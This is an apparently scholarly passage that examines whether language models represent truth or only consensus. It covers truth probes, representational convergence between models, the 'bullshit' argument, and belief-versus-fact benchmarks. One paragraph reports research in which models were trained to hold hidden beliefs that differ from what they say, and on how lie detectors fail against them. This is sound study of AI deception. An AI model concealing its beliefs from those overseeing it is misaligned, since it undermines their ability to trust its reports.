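| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.54 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |

On the unaltered statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the slopes in that row reflect a real loss. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the non-linear probe for this model had a much steeper slope of −1.76. The slope was about as steep on questions the model had answered correctly.

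The near-zero slopes for the Gemma-3 models could reflect a low starting AUC rather than robustness. Haller and colleagues excluded Llama 3.2 1B from their comparison of model sizes because its AUC started at only 0.59, leaving it little room to fall. Gemma-3 4B's linear probe had a slope of 0.00 on all four collections, which is also the result a probe that had learned nothing would produce.

The results for Llama 3.1 70B are also hard to interpret. Both of its probes declined more steeply than those of the 8-billion-parameter model, but its own judgments held up better. The larger model may have used information that the probes missed. Haller and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the unaltered statements and kept it for the altered ones, so the information might have been easier to read in another layer.

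Perplexity is only a rough measure of unfamiliarity. The researchers compared it with how often six-token sequences from the statements appeared in OLMo's public training data. Statements with rarer sequences tended to have higher perplexity (a correlation of −0.69). AUC also fell as the sequences became rarer. The researchers claim that this decline was steeper than the one with perplexity, but their figures don't support that for the models' own judgments (0.36 against 0.64). Translation lowered AUC considerably without measurably raising perplexity, so higher perplexity can't explain every drop in AUC. Stray punctuation every five characters makes text both less familiar and harder to read, for people as well as models.

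These results count against the idea that models store truth independently of form. But they don't support the idea that models learn only form, because a true and a false statement about a city have the same form, and the probes separated them accurately before the alterations.

### Invented places and fictional ones

Some statements have the form of a factual claim, but there are no facts that could make them true or false. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds. Synthetic statements contain made-up names that shouldn't appear in any training text, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Fictional statements come from known stories, such as one that places Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, in the Pacific Ocean.

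Dies and colleagues trained probes on sixteen open models to separate true statements from all others. They then retrained the probes with synthetic statements labeled as true and tested them on the same set of actually true statements. They counted a retraction whenever the original probe had accepted a true statement and the retrained one rejected it. They repeated this with fictional statements, and with random numbers in place of a statement's activations.

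| Subject | Synthetic labeled true | Fictional labeled true | Random numbers labeled true |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Medical uses of drugs | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% |

The percentages are shares of all the true statements tested. Synthetic statements did barely more damage than random numbers for cities, but far more for word definitions.

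Retraining changed the probe but not the language model's activations for the real truths, so "retraction" here doesn't mean that the model gave up a belief. In activation space, synthetic statements lay fairly close to both true and false ones, while fictional statements lay further away. A probe that has to accept claims about invented words may therefore have to move its boundary through the real definitions. This suggests that activations partly reflect whether a sentence resembles an ordinary factual claim, even if its words refer to nothing.

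Dies and colleagues also tested the models' answers. They put 100 synthetic or fictional statements in the prompt and asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. The synthetic statements made the models retract 36.3% of truths about cities, 27.1% of those about drugs and 21.4% of those about words. The fictional statements made them retract 26.1%, 24.6% and 18.4%, respectively.

Without the added statements, the models called only 61.3% of the truths about cities true, so synthetic statements overturned more than half of those judgments. But fictional statements also had a large effect, and the experiment didn't include a prompt with 100 ordinary truths, so much of the instability could come from the length of the list. The extra effect of unfamiliar names is the difference between the synthetic and fictional conditions, which is 10.2 percentage points for cities and about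 3 for the other subjects.

### Statements on which truth and consensus part

A decisive test would need statements for which truth and textual consensus differ. For a model trained on medical texts from before 1980, they might look like this:

| Statement | In fact | According to the texts |
|---|---|---|
| The stomach produces acid. | True | True |
| The stomach pumps blood. | False | False |
| Bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. | True | False or not mentioned |
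| Stress causes most stomach ulcers. | False | True |

A researcher would train the probe on uncontroversial statements, such as those about acid and blood, and test it on the statements about ulcers. If the probe scored bacteria higher than stress, and also scored the correct explanation higher in many other cases of discarded theories, it would be detecting something closer to truth than to consensus. The true and false statements would also need to match in length, negation and tone.

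Matching the style of false answers to that of true ones is difficult. Namjoo and colleagues found that probes can learn the style of TruthfulQA's answers, and tried to write false answers with as many negations and hedges as the true ones. They warn in their instructions that adding a negation to a myth can easily make it true, as in "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon."

Questions about popular misconceptions provide a partial version of the test for current models. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes with methods that rely on a model's outputs, such as asking it whether an answer is true. On TruthfulQA, which tests these misconceptions, the output methods scored between 0.44 and 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing, and probes trained with labels scored between 0.80 and 0.94. Burns and colleagues' method, which doesn't use labels, scored between 0.54 and 0.85. In one model,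 Qwen2-7B, the gap between probes and output methods nearly disappeared on ordinary questions, where asking the model scored 0.93 to 0.95.

The activations therefore contain information about misconceptions that the models' own judgments don't reflect. But some of that information may be about the style of the answers. Even if none of it is, a probe could score well by detecting the consensus of reference works, so the test separates truth from popular opinion but not from expert opinion.

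*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer, because it applies truth probes to falsehoods that people in a past era believed. It also trained a separate probe to distinguish these from claims that people of the era would have rejected. The second probe's direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so we can infer little about a statement's position along one from its position along the other. This is evidence that a truth probe doesn't detect whether a claim was ever widely believed. The probe could still be detecting present-day consensus, since a current model's training texts describe many of these old beliefs as mistakes. The paper also cautions that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

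A conversation can also change a truth probe's readings. *Not One Belief* fitted a probe after a model's first answer, kept the probe fixed and followed its readings after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the readings moved with the answer the model settled on. The facts hadn't changed between turns, so this probe seems to have tracked the model's current answer at least as much as the truth.

Using probes to detect lies requires an independent way to establish what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer it gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers wanted cases where the model demonstrably knew the answer, so they discarded every question on which its default belief was false. This makes sense for studying lies, but it removes the questions on which belief and truth differ.

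Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to have hidden beliefs that differed from what they said, and checked those beliefs in their chains of thought. When a prompt told models to lie, lie detectors that used activations or output probabilities worked better on more capable models, but all of them did much worse on the 13 trained models. A language model that judged the chains of thought still reached 0.82 balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were readable there. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. So if a probe gave the bacterial theory a low score in a model trained on old medical texts, the model might not believe the theory, or the probe might have missed the belief.

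## What agreement between models shows

A truth probe examines one model at a time and usually depends on labels from people, but several models can be compared without labels. If networks with different designs and training data came to organize the same inputs in the same way, the explanation might be the world that all their data came from. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this is happening, and that networks are recovering a statistical model of the world behind their data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects on a wall. In the hypothesis, texts and photographs correspond to the shadows.

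### The argument from convergence

In this literature, a representation is the list of numbers a network computes for an input, such as its activations at one layer. Researchers can't match two networks' lists number by number, because the lists differ in length and order. They compare which inputs each network places close together. The argument then runs:

1. As networks become more capable, they represent the same inputs more alike, even if they differ in design, training task and kind of data.
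2. What networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text have in common is the world that produced both.
3. The best explanation of the growing likeness is that each network is approaching an accurate statistical model of that world.
4. Therefore capable networks are converging on a shared model of reality.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that could do more visual tasks were also more alike. They then ran 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia through vision models and their captions through language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

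Networks may develop similar representations because a network that has to handle many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favor simple solutions. These pressures might make networks alike without making them accurate, since a simple and useful representation of the training data could still include the data's mistakes.

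To connect likeness with reality, Huh and colleagues describe an idealized world made up of separate events. A network observes the events through pictures, words or some other medium, and learns to tell events that occur close together from random pairs. At the optimum, the similarity it assigns to two events a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

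K measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If each makes up 10% of all events, they would appear together in 1% of pairs by chance. If they actually appear together in 5% of pairs, K is log 5, or about 1.6. The proof also assumes that every event has exactly one picture and one description. Pictures and descriptions then have the same probabilities as the events they represent, so a picture network and a text network learn the same similarities.

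Medical writing before 1980 did not fit that assumption, because ulcers and bacteria occurred together in patients but were rarely mentioned together in print. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only when observations lose no information. They expect larger models to hallucinate less, but only if the training data is complete and varied enough. They also expect a larger model's biases to match those of its data more accurately, which would mean that the model is converging on the text.

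### Counting shared neighbors

Most of their evidence rests on a score called mutual nearest-neighbor overlap. For each of n inputs, the researcher finds the k inputs that model X places closest to it, does the same for model Y, and counts how many appear on both lists:

$$S = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{nk}$$

Here m₁ is the number of neighbors that the first input's two lists share, m₂ the number for the second input, and so on. The score is 1 if the lists always match and 0 if they never share a member. In this made-up example, there are five inputs and k is 2:

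| Input | Nearest in the image model | Nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| wolf | dog, cat | dog, moon | 1 |
| cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| moon | banana, wolf | wolf, dog | 1 |
| banana | moon, cat | dog, cat | 1 |

The image model puts the banana next to the crescent moon because they have similar shapes, and the language model puts the wolf next to the moon because they appear together in stories. The models share 7 of 10 neighbors, so the score is 0.7. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here, so 0.7 is less impressive than it looks.

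With 1,024 inputs and ten neighbors each, any one pair of layers would score about 0.01 by chance. The highest score between language and vision models was about 0.16, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbors in ten on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

### The dispute over what converges

Other measures use the distances between all pairs of inputs. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if two models' similarities match for every pair of inputs, apart from overall scale. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA can rise with model size even between unrelated networks. Wider layers produce more numbers per input, which creates more accidental similarity when there are few inputs. Researchers also tend to report the best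 match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely.

To measure the accidental part, they paired each picture with a random caption, recomputed the score, and repeated this many times. They then found the threshold τ that only about 5% of these scores exceeded, and calculated

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

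Calibration turns a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 into (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.20. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbors but not on how far apart they are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

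Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that calibrating the best match can hide a real trend. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.50, and the highest score any of its layers reaches by chance is 0.20. Its calibrated score is 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38. A larger model's best layer scores 0.60, but a different layer, one that played no part in the match, reaches 0.45 by chance. The calibrated score is now 0.15/0.55, or about 0.27, so the larger model looks less aligned although its best layer matches better. (These numbers are also made up.)

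Something like this may have happened with real models. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though neither figure is statistically reliable with only three model sizes. In the Pythia family, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families they tested. They conclude that convergence of the whole arrangement remains an open question. But their account has a gap, because calibrating every pair of layers before choosing the best also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which they had predicted wouldn't happen.

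The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. With Huh and colleagues' method, which clips extreme values, the similarity between the middle layers of BLOOMZ models and vision models rose with model size, with correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap. Without clipping, similarity fell with size, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92. Neighbor overlap holds up better than CKA after calibration, but the choice of whether to clip can reverse its trend too.

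You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that neighbor overlap and CKA differ in more than scale, since CKA depends on distances and neighbor overlap ignores them. They therefore devised a measure that covers all the inputs but also ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects every input (a minimum spanning tree), then counted the links that two models shared. After calibration, this overlap still generally rose with capability. The trend flattened as they required the lengths of the shared links to match more closely, and the same happened with shared neighbors.

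Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbor, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. It is weak evidence that models converge on which things are related, near or far, and not on the distances between them.

Measured agreement also depends on the number of inputs. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) raised that number from 1,024 to about a million, the link between a language model's capability and its neighbor overlap with vision models became much weaker. Models may agree that a picture shows a dog without agreeing on which of a thousand other dogs it most resembles. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to this finer comparison. In their own test, the median overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The chance level fell faster, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose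 from about twice chance to about 14 times chance.

These studies support a modest version of the argument's opening premise. Vision and language models share some structure, well above chance, but how that structure changes as models become more capable depends on the measure, the test set and how the data is prepared.

### What similar structure can represent

Even perfect similarity between two models' representations would not show whether the models had learned which statements are true. Suppose one model places true statements on the left of some boundary and false ones on the right, and a second model has the mirror image of this arrangement. The distances between statements are the same in both, so neighbor overlap and CKA are exactly 1. If both models answer "true" for statements on the left, they contradict each other on every statement. The example is artificial, but it shows that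 these measures do not detect which statements a model treats as true.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a more general objection, based on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about the mind. A certain brain state normally occurs when someone sees a dog, but a horse in bad light can also cause it. We want to say that the state represents a dog and the horse case is a mistake. But if a state represented whatever it correlates with, this one would represent "dog, or horse in bad light", and there would be no mistake.

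In a language model trained on medical texts from before 1980, a state that links ulcers to acid could represent a claim about stomachs or a habit of medical writers. Every sentence in the corpus fits both readings. Finding the same state in a second model wouldn't help decide between them, because both readings would fit that model equally well.

Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie what a state represents to its function, or what the system uses it to do. In Nicholas Shea's version, functions can come from learning as well as evolution, so artificial systems aren't excluded. Researchers would then have to trace how a model uses a state and how that use contributes to the model's success or failure. The objection doesn't rule out that models represent reality, and it has little force against a modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge only on a shared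 statistical model of whatever generates their data.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations can't converge to this "statistical model of reality" because it isn't a representation. This seems to be mainly a problem of wording, because Huh and colleagues also describe the endpoint as a representation *of* the probabilities of events, and networks could converge to such a representation.

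### Similar activations and wrong answers

If models were alike because they represent the world accurately, we might expect them to be most alike where they are right. Usama and Chang (2026) tested this in *Convergence Without Understanding*, using 16 open language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and 800 problems, 200 each on school mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For the main comparison, they measured the activations of 14 of the models at the last token of each problem, before the model began its answer.

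Average CKA between models was higher on the hardest problems, which at most 4 of the 14 models solved, than on the easiest, which at least 10 solved (0.897 versus 0.830). Neighbor overlap was also higher on the hardest problems (0.645 versus 0.584). Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, and for common sense the gap was only 0.007. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

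Their check on untrained networks makes all of these scores harder to interpret. Networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for trained ones in the same comparison. Neighbor overlap was also higher without training (0.592 against 0.435). Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from their shared design, and high similarity on hard problems may only mean that the models have barely processed them.

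Usama and Chang also report a "generation gap". In each model, they found the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be right. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Despite the name, these figures compare earlier and later layers during a single pass over the problem, not the reasoning that models write out. Later layers prepare the next token, and the models have different vocabularies, so their activations could differ even when their answers agree. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because a separate analysis in the paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers.

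Finally, the researchers tested whether the models use the information they share. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would be right. The probe was correct 66% of the time on other models, barely better than the 62.9% it would have scored by always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the directions that the probe relied on from the activations, only 1.5% of answers changed.

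That figure comes from the five problems that all 14 models had solved. On the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed. Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness but hardly use it. The test is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The probe may have picked up signs that a question was easy, which a model doesn't need in order to answer it. The method also misses information that isn't stored along a few straight directions.

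### When agreement is evidence for truth

People rarely compare activations when they want to know whether to believe an answer. They ask several models and see whether the answers match. How much a match is worth depends on how often the models are wrong together. Let r be the share of questions on which two models are both right, w the share on which both are wrong, and c the fraction of those shared failures on which they give the *same* wrong answer. If each question has one right answer, then

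$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree}) = \frac{r}{r + wc}$$

In each row of this table, both models are right on 80% of questions with four options. The numbers are invented.

| How the errors relate | r | w | c | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with wrong answers picked at random | 64% | 4% | 1/3 | 98% |
| Often on the same questions, usually the same answer | 72% | 12% | 3/4 | 89% |
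| Identical | 80% | 20% | 1 | 80% |

When the errors are identical, the second model adds nothing. Agreement is strong evidence when the sources' errors are independent, which means that once we know the true answer, learning what one source said doesn't help us predict the other. For answers A and B and a true answer t, the condition is

$$P(A,B\mid t) = P(A\mid t)\,P(B\mid t)$$

Two models trained on the same texts violate this. If one pre-1980 model names acid as the cause of ulcers, we learn that the medical library probably does too, and we can predict the other model's answer. Agreement among ten such models would be excellent evidence of what the library contains, but no better evidence of what causes ulcers than the library itself. The models' 80% average wouldn't help either, because r is close to 0 and c is close to 1 on the questions where the shared texts are wrong.

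Researchers have to compare two models' wrong answers to find c, because similar activations don't show that the models made the same mistake. In Usama and Chang's data, activation similarity (CKA) was highest, at 0.959, when both models were wrong, but it was also higher when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906).

The value of c should depend heavily on the kind of error in the training texts. Krestnikov's random errors were spread over many wrong answers, so two models that learned from them would often give different wrong answers. His coherent errors left only one wrong answer per problem for both models to learn. When asked for Kalai's birthday three times, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, so comparing answers would have exposed the guessing. But models that have all learned that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck will agree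 about it. Agreement between models is therefore a useful check on invented details but a poor one on popular misconceptions.

Shared text probably explains part of the likeness inside models, too. Usama and Chang cite work that identifies overlap in training data and tasks as one of its causes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and similar uses. The two kinds of model agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. Bangachev and colleagues attribute this to sampling, since a model trained on more examples of a word can estimate its place more accurately. Frequent repetition would increase agreement on a false claim just as well as on a true one.

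Huh and colleagues' best reply is their comparison between pictures and text. A camera doesn't record what a writer believes, so agreement between a language model and a vision model trained without text is less likely to come from shared errors than agreement between two language models. In their example, patterns of which colors occur together in images and patterns of color words in text yield roughly the same arrangement of colors, which resembles human perception. This is good evidence that language models learn something about how things look, not only the form of sentences about them.

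The evidence from agreement between models doesn't extend far beyond what a camera can record. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and most of medicine's old mistakes concerned causes, which a photograph rarely shows. Models can also share errors that come from how their images were made. Ten image models trained on slides made with Palmer's stain would all have missed the bacteria, and one laboratory with a better stain could have proved them wrong.

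## Assertion without concern for truth

Ten models trained on the same old medical library would all say flatly that acid causes ulcers. A doctor who writes that sentence in a textbook asserts it, and her readers can hold her responsible for it. Philosophers disagree about whether a model asserts anything when it produces the same words, and whether the truth of those words influences its output at all.

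### What a speaker takes on by asserting something

An actor who shouts "The theatre is on fire!" in a play hasn't told the audience that it is, but an usher who runs in and shouts the same words has. The philosopher Robert Brandom explains the difference by commitment. The usher takes responsibility for the claim, so she must give reasons if challenged, or withdraw it if she has none. Until she withdraws it, others can repeat it on her authority. Other philosophers define assertion by a norm, a rule that makes an assertion improper if broken. The rule might be to assert only what is true, or only what one has good reason to believe. Timothy Williamson's rule is stricter, requiring speakers to assert only what they know.

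Williamson uses a lottery to argue that people should assert only what they know. The organizers have drawn one winning ticket out of a million but haven't announced it. "Your ticket didn't win" is almost certainly true, yet it would be wrong to tell a ticket holder so based on the odds alone, because the speaker doesn't know it. Critics of language models similarly complain that a high probability is the wrong kind of basis for a flat statement. This seems fair when a model guesses someone's birthday, but less obviously so when it outputs 56 for 7 times 8, since the probability may then come from something like a calculation.

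Chatbots meet some of Brandom's conditions. They can give reasons for a claim, and they often withdraw it when a user points out a mistake. But the withdrawal usually lasts only for that conversation, and the next user may get the same false claim. A model also has no money or reputation to lose, so people hold the company that runs it responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's claim, even though no employee had made or checked it.

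The truth norm is the easiest to apply, because a sentence can be false no matter who or what produced it. The knowledge norm is much harder to apply, because it depends on whether models know anything.

### The argument that ChatGPT's output is bullshit

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to pay attention to the truth, because she wants her audience to believe something else, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt's example is an orator who goes on about his country's great and blessed history. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, not to deceive them about history, and he would say the same things whether or not they were true. Some of them may well be true, so bullshit needn't be false.

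Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) applied this to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker tries to mislead the audience about what he is up to, as the orator does, and "soft" if he doesn't. Their argument for the soft kind runs:

1. Output is bullshit if it comes from a source that is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT's function is to produce text that resembles human writing, which it does by choosing likely next words.
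3. A system with that function is indifferent to truth.
4. Therefore ChatGPT's output is bullshit, including the parts that are true.

They also object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system has misperceived something and that false answers come from a malfunction. The same process produces both true and false answers. Whether the output is also hard bullshit depends on whether ChatGPT can have intentions, which they treat as a more difficult question.

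The argument depends on what "indifferent" means. If it means having no attitude towards truth, the argument applies to anything without a mind, including a thermometer. But a thermometer's readings aren't bullshit, because they vary with the temperature. If "indifferent" means that the output doesn't depend on what is true, then the third premise is a claim about how trained models work, and it needs evidence.

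A system's function or training objective can't supply that evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann, who criticized truth probes, also criticize arguments that models can't have beliefs because they only predict text. Tracking the truth can serve another goal. Natural selection favors reproduction, not accuracy, but an animal with an accurate sense of where the predators are will tend to have more offspring. Similarly, the small transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues learned to separate true texts from false ones although they were trained only for prediction.

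Those transformers don't fit Frankfurt's categories well. They made the usual attribute less probable in false texts than in true ones, so their output wasn't indifferent to truth in the thermometer's sense. But nothing in the training favored true output over false. A person who worked this way would be closer to a skilled mimic than to a liar or Frankfurt's orator.

The second premise is also incomplete for a chatbot, because post-training rewards the model for things other than prediction. Depending on what the developers reward, this could either strengthen or weaken the output's dependence on truth.

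### How models and people judged news outlets

One way to look for indifference to truth is to ask models to judge someone else's reliability and examine the basis for their judgments. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, the homepages of 2,286 English-language news outlets. Each model had to label every outlet reliable or unreliable, place it politically and list keywords to justify the label. The researchers compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites by explicit criteria. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

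The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable outlets. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. The models also rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation occur together in the training data, which leads the models to penalize legitimate outlets whose language overlaps with that of extremists.

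From these and other results, they conclude that models may judge by word associations and statistical expectations instead of reasoning from context and explicit standards. They call the outcome "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification. The political pattern is their best evidence that models judge this way, because the models seem to have treated a feature that often accompanies unreliability as unreliability itself.

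The keywords are much weaker evidence. The models listed words such as "conspiracy" and "misinformation" for outlets they had called unreliable, but a careful human rater would probably choose the same words. The keywords a model gives to support its label also may not be what produced the label.

In another test the models received only an outlet's web address. Gemini's F1-score, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 instead of 0.79. The models must therefore have relied largely on what they had learned about the outlets in training. This is evidence against the idea that they judged by surface plausibility, since an address contains no prose that could sound plausible. They seem to have reproduced the outlets' reputations, much as people do when they have heard of a newspaper,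 and this is closer to repeating a textual consensus than to judging by form.

The comparison with people used different outlets and a different model. Fifty Italian speakers with no training in assessing news each chose five of six criteria and ranked them. They then browsed six Italian sites, read up to two articles on each, rated each site on their criteria and said whether it was reliable. A chain of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps for the 27 outlets it could access.

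The agents identified all the unreliable outlets, but they also rejected 77% of those that people had called reliable. A rater who called every outlet unreliable would also have caught all the unreliable ones. The people did worse, with verdicts that showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard. Both groups put factual accuracy first. The agents then favored ownership transparency, which professional fact-checkers also look at, while the people gave more weight to tone and writing quality.

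On this evidence, the people relied more on surface plausibility than the agents did. Loru and colleagues reply that the agents' choice of criteria may itself be a pattern learned from text. This is possible, because choosing a good criterion isn't the same as applying it. The experiment can't settle the matter, because reading a homepage and two articles gave neither group much chance to verify anything. A better test would change a fact that the reader could look up, keep the article's style fixed, and see whether the rating changed.

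*Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), a preprint of the same study, states that word associations and statistical expectations "replace contextual reasoning". The journal version says more cautiously that the models may rely on them. The data support this weaker claim, though more strongly for political language than for reliability in general.

### The claim that models cannot represent truth

Walter Quattrociocchi, a co-author of the study, makes a stronger claim in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, 2026). He writes that a model can't know when it is hallucinating because it "cannot represent truth in the first place", and he compares it to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body.

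His account of the news experiment is hard to match with the journal article. He writes that the models' justifications reflected patterns of language, while people considered external facts, earlier events and their own experience. The journal article describes no written justifications from the participants, only their choice of criteria, ratings on five-point scales and yes-or-no verdicts. He also says that models cannot form expectations about a source, such as an outlet's record of careful reporting, but judging an outlet by its address alone looks very much like doing so.

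Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc make the theoretical case by describing text generation as a random walk on a graph. Each token is a point, the model moves from point to point with probabilities that depend on the text so far, and a conclusion is only the place where the walk stops. Settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, change how the walk explores the graph but don't direct it towards truth.

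Describing a model's output as a random walk is accurate, but it leaves out what sets the probabilities. Each step can depend on anything the network can compute from the text so far. A network that multiplies correctly will give "56" nearly all the probability after "7 × 8 =", and its output will still be a random walk. We could also describe a person's typing as a walk from letter to letter without learning anything about what she believes. So the description doesn't establish that models lack a representation of truth.

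Evidence from inside models also weakens the claim that they cannot represent truth. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's judgments by shifting its activations along a truth direction. But that direction might represent what people commonly believe, so models may still not represent truth as distinct from consensus. Neither the graph nor the news study tests this possibility.

### Telling a belief from a fact

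A speaker can also mention a claim without asserting it. "I believe that bacteria cause ulcers" is true if the speaker believes it, even if bacteria don't cause ulcers, whereas "I know that bacteria cause ulcers" is true only if they do. A system that had learned only the form of assertions might confuse the two sentences, because both contain the same statement about bacteria.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. GPT-4o got 98.2% right when X was true but 64.4% when X was false. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

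According to Nature Asia's summary of the same title (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to confirm a user's false belief than a true one. For other people's beliefs, the drop in accuracy was only 1.6%. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the newer models confirmed 62.6% of false beliefs in the first person and 95% of those in the third. The models can evidently distinguish belief from fact to some extent, since they usually do so when the belief is someone else's.

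This is a failure of comprehension, but not the one the bullshit argument predicts. A system indifferent to truth would have no reason to treat a user's true and false beliefs differently. The models often corrected the user instead of answering, so the truth of the claim affected their responses even where it was irrelevant.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) traced the errors to that habit. They gave ten open models the same 1,000 statements, half of them false, with 18 ways of expressing a belief. Accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones with "I believe", and 49 points higher with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. Fact-checking explains this reversal, since a model that checks a false claim will find that the user was right to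 doubt it.

The largest gap, 50 points, came from "I vaguely remember that X". A flaw in the benchmark may explain part of this gap. Many philosophers hold that nobody can remember that something happened if it didn't, so "no" is a defensible answer when X is false.

In a sample of the models' chains of thought, 42.9% mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these chains led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Nguyen and Salim tested whether the checking caused the errors by adding an instruction that required, permitted or forbade it. The table shows how often the models then confirmed the user's attitude to a false claim.

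| The user says | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

One added instruction removed most of the errors about ordinary beliefs. The models could do the task but had often answered a different question, whether X was true. Even just permitting fact-checking also helped a little, so some of the benefit may come from making the task clearer.

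The researchers also reduced the models' attention to the claim while they answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% and barely affected the model's ability to say whether a claim was true. The other nine models showed small, mixed or no effects. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so we can't tell from their results how the most capable current systems behave.

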